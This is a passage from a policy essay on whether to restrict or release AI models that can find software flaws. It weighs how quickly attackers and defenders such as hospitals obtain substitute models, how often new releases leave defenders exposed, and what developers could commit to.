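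Restrictions can delay defenders more than attackers. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the most powerful tools. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. The attackers are faster because they can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries. After a year of restriction, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute, compared with 50% for a defender. An immediate release would therefore expand defenders' access more than attackers'.

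But the same release would help criminals who had no other way to get such a model, and nobody could recall the copies. Commey compares four policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The numbers above are illustrative, so they can't show which policy is best for a particular model, but they suggest that a developer should estimate the delay separately for foreign intelligence services, ordinary criminals and hospitals. A fixed end date and published rules for admission would make it harder to turn a temporary head start into lasting control.

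### Defense as a reason to race ahead

A developer can cite defenders' needs to justify building a stronger model as quickly as possible. The argument is partly right, because a country that stopped improving its models could lose its lead. But each new model may find flaws that the previous one missed, which starts another round of repairs.

The hospital in the earlier example needs six months to complete a repair and has a three-month lead over attackers, so each new model exposes it for three months, assuming that attackers learn nothing from the patches. It is exposed for a quarter of the time if developers introduce one such model a year, and for three-quarters of the time if they introduce one every four months, even though its head start on each model is the same. More frequent models could also slow each repair, because the hospital's staff might have to handle several at once.

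Better defenses could let developers release models sooner with less risk. Fist and colleagues suggest that the US government might not have restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable after its release if, at the start of 2026, software had been highly secure and experts had been able to patch it quickly. The prospect of avoiding such restrictions gives developers a commercial reason to pay for repairs, but each can free ride on the others because repairs would make restrictions less likely for all of them.

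A developer could show its commitment to defense by promising not to release its next major model until most hospitals and utilities have installed fixes for the serious flaws that its last model found. OpenAI's April plan provides for tightening or removing users' access when risks rise, but it does not promise to delay a new model until defenders have installed fixes.
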